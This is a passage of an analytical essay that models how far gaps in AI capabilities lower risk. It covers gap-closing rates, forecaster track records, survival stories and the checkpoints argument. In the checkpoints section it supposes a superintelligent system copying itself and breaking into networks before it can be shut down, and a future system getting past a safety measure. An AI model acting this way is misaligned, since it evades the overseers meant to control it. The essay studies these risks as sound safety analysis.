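| Freelance projects | No | Partly | No | No | About two-fifths closed |
| Epoch's office work | No | Partly | No | No | Open |
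| City taxis | No, needs millions of miles | Yes, paid staff | Yes | No | Partly closed after many years |
| Care robots | No | Very little | Yes | No | Open |

These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are only a rough guide. The Remote Labor Index fits them badly, because people have to judge each project by hand and the score still rose sixteenfold in a year, perhaps because skills that developers trained on checkable work carried over. Rutherford's case fits worse. Atomic power was expensive, physical and slow to test, but one man removed the obstacle with an idea he had while thinking about a speech. Slow trial and error is therefore a reason to expect slow progress only when progress depends on trial and error.

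These conditions also distinguish between the harms that people worry about. An intruder knows at once whether a password worked, can try thousands of targets from a desk, can use ready-made tools, and needs to succeed only once. The claim that AI can't carry out serious cyberattacks was therefore unlikely to hold up, and it didn't. For biological weapons, the advice a model gives resembles cyberattacks in these respects, while the laboratory work is more like the robotics in Brooks's predictions. The claim that machines can't run mines, chip factories and power stations without people is also similar to those predictions, and so far it has held up as well as they have.

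## How much confidence a gap can support

Nobody can be certain that a gap will last through period T, so premise 3 is better stated as a probability. We can then work out how much a gap lowers the risk and how much depends on other things.

### Risk with and without the gap

Let *A* be the chance of serious harm over a period by routes that do not need the missing ability X. Let *G* be the chance that AI systems gain X during the period. Let *B* be the chance that, if they do, harm follows before the period ends by a route that needs X. The total risk *R* is then roughly

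$$R = A + G \times B$$

The sum counts a case twice if both kinds of harm happen, but this makes little difference when the chances are small. The numbers in the table are illustrative and cover five years.

| Situation | A | G | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harm needs X, and the gap probably lasts | 0% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All harm needs X, and the gap probably closes | 0% | 90% | 20% | 18% |
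| Some harm doesn't need X, and the gap probably lasts | 5% | 10% | 20% | 7% |
| All harm needs X, the gap probably closes, and safeguards are good | 0% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

If all harm needs X, a lasting gap cuts the risk from 18% to 2%. But no gap can bring the risk below *A*, and for cyberattacks *A* is clearly above zero. The last row has the lowest risk even though the gap probably closes. LeCun's list of missing abilities concerns *G*, while his case for guardrails concerns *B*.

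*B* is the hardest of the three to estimate because it is a conditional forecast, which nobody can check if AI never gains X. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### How fast gaps close

The simplest model of *G* assumes a constant closing rate: if the gap is still open, the chance that it closes in the next month is always the same. If *m* is the median closing time, the chance that the gap is still open after time *t* is

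$$P(\text{open}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/m}$$

For a median of 18 months, five years is 3.33 medians, and the chance is about 10%.

| Median closing time | Open after 1 year | Open after 5 years | Open after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 years | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 years | 97% | 84% | 71% |

On this model, someone who is 90% sure that a gap will last at least five more years must think the median time to close it is about 33 years. Few critics give such an estimate, and one can't be derived from the AAAI survey because it didn't specify a date.

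A long history of failed attempts is one good reason to expect a gap to close slowly. Suppose someone initially thinks a gap is equally likely to have a median closing time of 18 months or 20 years. If it is still open after one year, the chance that the 20-year median is right rises only to about 60%. After five years, it is 89%. Household robotics still has gaps after decades of work, so we should expect them to close more slowly than a gap on a benchmark released last spring. Only years of serious effort should count, though, and Brooks blames some of the delay in care robots on a lack of funding.

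A gap may also close slowly because progress on it depends on something developers can't hurry, such as trials with physical robots or the growth of computer hardware. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), who thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly. They expected improvements made after a model's main training to be the most likely to speed up. A critic therefore has a better case for slow progress when closing the gap requires a lot of additional hardware than when fine-tuning or a scaffold might close it.

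Progress can also slow when a source of easy gains runs out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to METR's January 2026 update, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing, because that share can't keep growing quickly forever. The reasoning is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November, when the reported doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to a tenfold increase a year.

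The rate at which gaps close can also rise. In METR's survey, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median estimate was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. If the closing rate tripled at the start of the period, a gap with a median closing time of five years would have a 12.5% chance of still being open after five years, instead of 50%.

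### When several gaps must close

Some harms need more than one missing ability. A takeover by AI might require long-term memory, reliable planning and control of physical machinery, for example. If three gaps must all close and each has a 50% chance of closing in the period, the chance that all three do is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

This assumes that the gaps close independently. If a single advance would close all three, and nothing else would close any of them, the chance that all three close is 50%. A long list of missing abilities therefore provides much less safety if one advance would supply them all.

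Even a modest chance of a single advance that closes all three gaps makes it much more likely that they all close. Suppose that advance has a 30% chance, and each gap can also close independently, so that each has a 50% chance of closing overall. The chance that all three close is then about 32%, mostly because of that advance, compared with 12.5% if the gaps could only close independently.

Patel's argument about automated AI research describes a single advance that could help close every remaining gap, because AI that was very good at research could work on them all at once. Physical machinery is the most likely exception, because somebody would still have to build and test it. Critics who multiply the probabilities of each gap closing need to explain why closing one gap wouldn't make the others more likely to close.

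### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts of *G* are useful only if people can predict AI progress reasonably well. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what later happened in AI.

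| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four misses were in the same direction, although unlikely things do happen, and the results are related, so they count for less than four separate misses. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. They underestimated software and overestimated heavy equipment, which suggests that their errors don't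 simply reflect a general caution about technology.

Later forecasts of AI were often too slow as well. In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a constant rate, that is about a 6% chance each year. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

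The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by the panel, other researchers and Todd himself with what happened. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a useful check on his account by scoring 421 people's forecasts for a single year.

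| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI solves a long-standing mathematics problem | About 2054, by AI researchers in December 2024 | Solution announced in September 2026 | Todd |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion, by superforecasters | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours, by experts | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
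| Best score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on Cybench, hacking exercises, in 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI raises its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high" in 2025 | 30% | It did | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's forecasters predicted benchmark results much better than the 2022 group. They were predicting only a year ahead, and nearly three-quarters of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They were nearly right about mathematics and somewhat too optimistic about software repairs. But they badly underestimated AI's progress at hacking, and thought it unlikely that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating. Those two questions bear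 most directly on serious harm. Epoch AI thinks one reason for these misses is that some forecasters expected companies to hide such results.

Forecasts of wider effects have been more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His review also covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, which may not be typical of the next 18.

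In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts were more accurate, but not clearly better than the program's. A critic who expects a trend to break therefore needs a specific reason, such as a physical input that can't grow as fast. A good forecasting record wouldn't settle the question of risk either, because accuracy on the short-term questions had no measurable relation to people's estimates of long-term risk. Those estimates depend heavily on *B*, and predicting benchmark scores gives forecasters little practice at judging *B*.

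### A plateau as one way to survive

Some people hope that AI will stop short of dangerous ability for good. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat this as one of four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- *Technical plateau*: the science proves too difficult, so nobody ever builds an extremely powerful system.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
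- *Alignment*: such systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

A technical plateau is premise 3 with T extended to thousands of years. The three philosophers raise several objections to it. AI might improve itself once it reached human level. Millions of human-level systems in charge of economies and weapons might be dangerous enough without superintelligence. Steady gains from extra computing power also suggest that human-level systems are coming. The philosophers mention the reply that scaling language models cannot produce planning, but note that such replies may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia.

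To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that each of the four fails, given that those before it have failed. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of success gets

$$0.5^4 = 6.25\%$$

as the chance of destruction, and so a 93.75% chance of survival. Other assumptions lead to very different answers.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
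|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the problems facing each route rule out the strong optimist's figures. They also consider someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction under 5%, alignment and oversight together must then succeed more than 75% of the time. So even someone who thinks such AI will probably never exist has to be quite confident that alignment or oversight would work in order to conclude that the risk is this low.

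This is a good test of whether someone's beliefs fit together, but it isn't independent evidence that the risk is at least 5%. The result depends on how finely one divides the ways to survive. With six routes at 50% each, the chance of destruction falls to 1.6%, and with three it rises to 12.5%. The 50% figures illustrate the method and aren't measurements.

The long period also makes oversight look worse than it would over a decade, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. A critic who claims only that the risk is low for the next ten years can accept all of this, but has to give up the claim that AI will never be dangerous.

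### Buying time

The limitations of AI systems can be valuable even if they are temporary. A capability gap that lasts five years gives researchers time to improve safeguards, governments time to pass laws, and companies time to repair weak software. The claim that a gap provides time is more modest than the claim that the risk is low, and much easier to defend.

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Suppose the chance of harm would be 20% if AI gained capability X today, and five years of work on safeguards would lower it to 10%. A five-year delay halves the risk if people do that work. If everyone relaxes because AI still lacks X, the delay postpones the harm without making it less likely. The Brookings article that found "still plenty of time" also called for progress on safety, which is the position consistent with this reasoning. Someone who cites the same limits as a reason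 not to prepare gives up most of the benefit of the delay.

### Checkpoints

Some critics accept that the gaps may close but expect people to step in before it is too late. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument and set it out in steps:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
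2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions along the way.

The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.

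Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in checkpoints that come after superintelligence, because a system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This is a fair reply to Schmidt, but it depends on superintelligence arriving first. If less capable systems automate the economy step by step, people will pass some of these checkpoints while they can still turn the systems off. One such checkpoint is the need for human labour in mines and chip factories, and people would readily notice if that need disappeared.

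They see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, provided that people recognise the danger and cooperate to stop. Neither condition is assured. Models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, tools for looking inside them can give plausible but wrong explanations, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, none did. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow the development of Astra shows that a company will sometimes act alone, but not that its competitors would do the same.

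The argument also needs the response to come in time. Measured from the moment AI gains the missing ability,

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose a company tests its models every four months and needs three months to build stronger safeguards. Up to seven months could pass between a model gaining a dangerous capability and the safeguards being in place. That is probably fast enough if the harm first requires a fleet of robots and new factories, but far too slow for a cyberattack that takes a few days.

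A warning may also prompt no response. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system that could destroy a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same measure. They conclude that preventing accidents can make a ban less likely, though they don't claim this is a reason to let any particular accident happen.

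Checkpoints lower *B* by the chance that people use them successfully. If people have an 80% chance of noticing the danger and, when they do, a 50% chance of responding in time, one checkpoint stops 40% of the harm. Two independent checkpoints would stop 64%. But if people miss the danger at the first checkpoint because the tests can't detect the ability, they will miss it at the second too, and the total falls to 60%. If responses also fail at both checkpoints for the same reason, such as competition between companies, the second checkpoint adds nothing and the total falls to 40%.

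A developer can improve these odds by responding before the gap closes, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.
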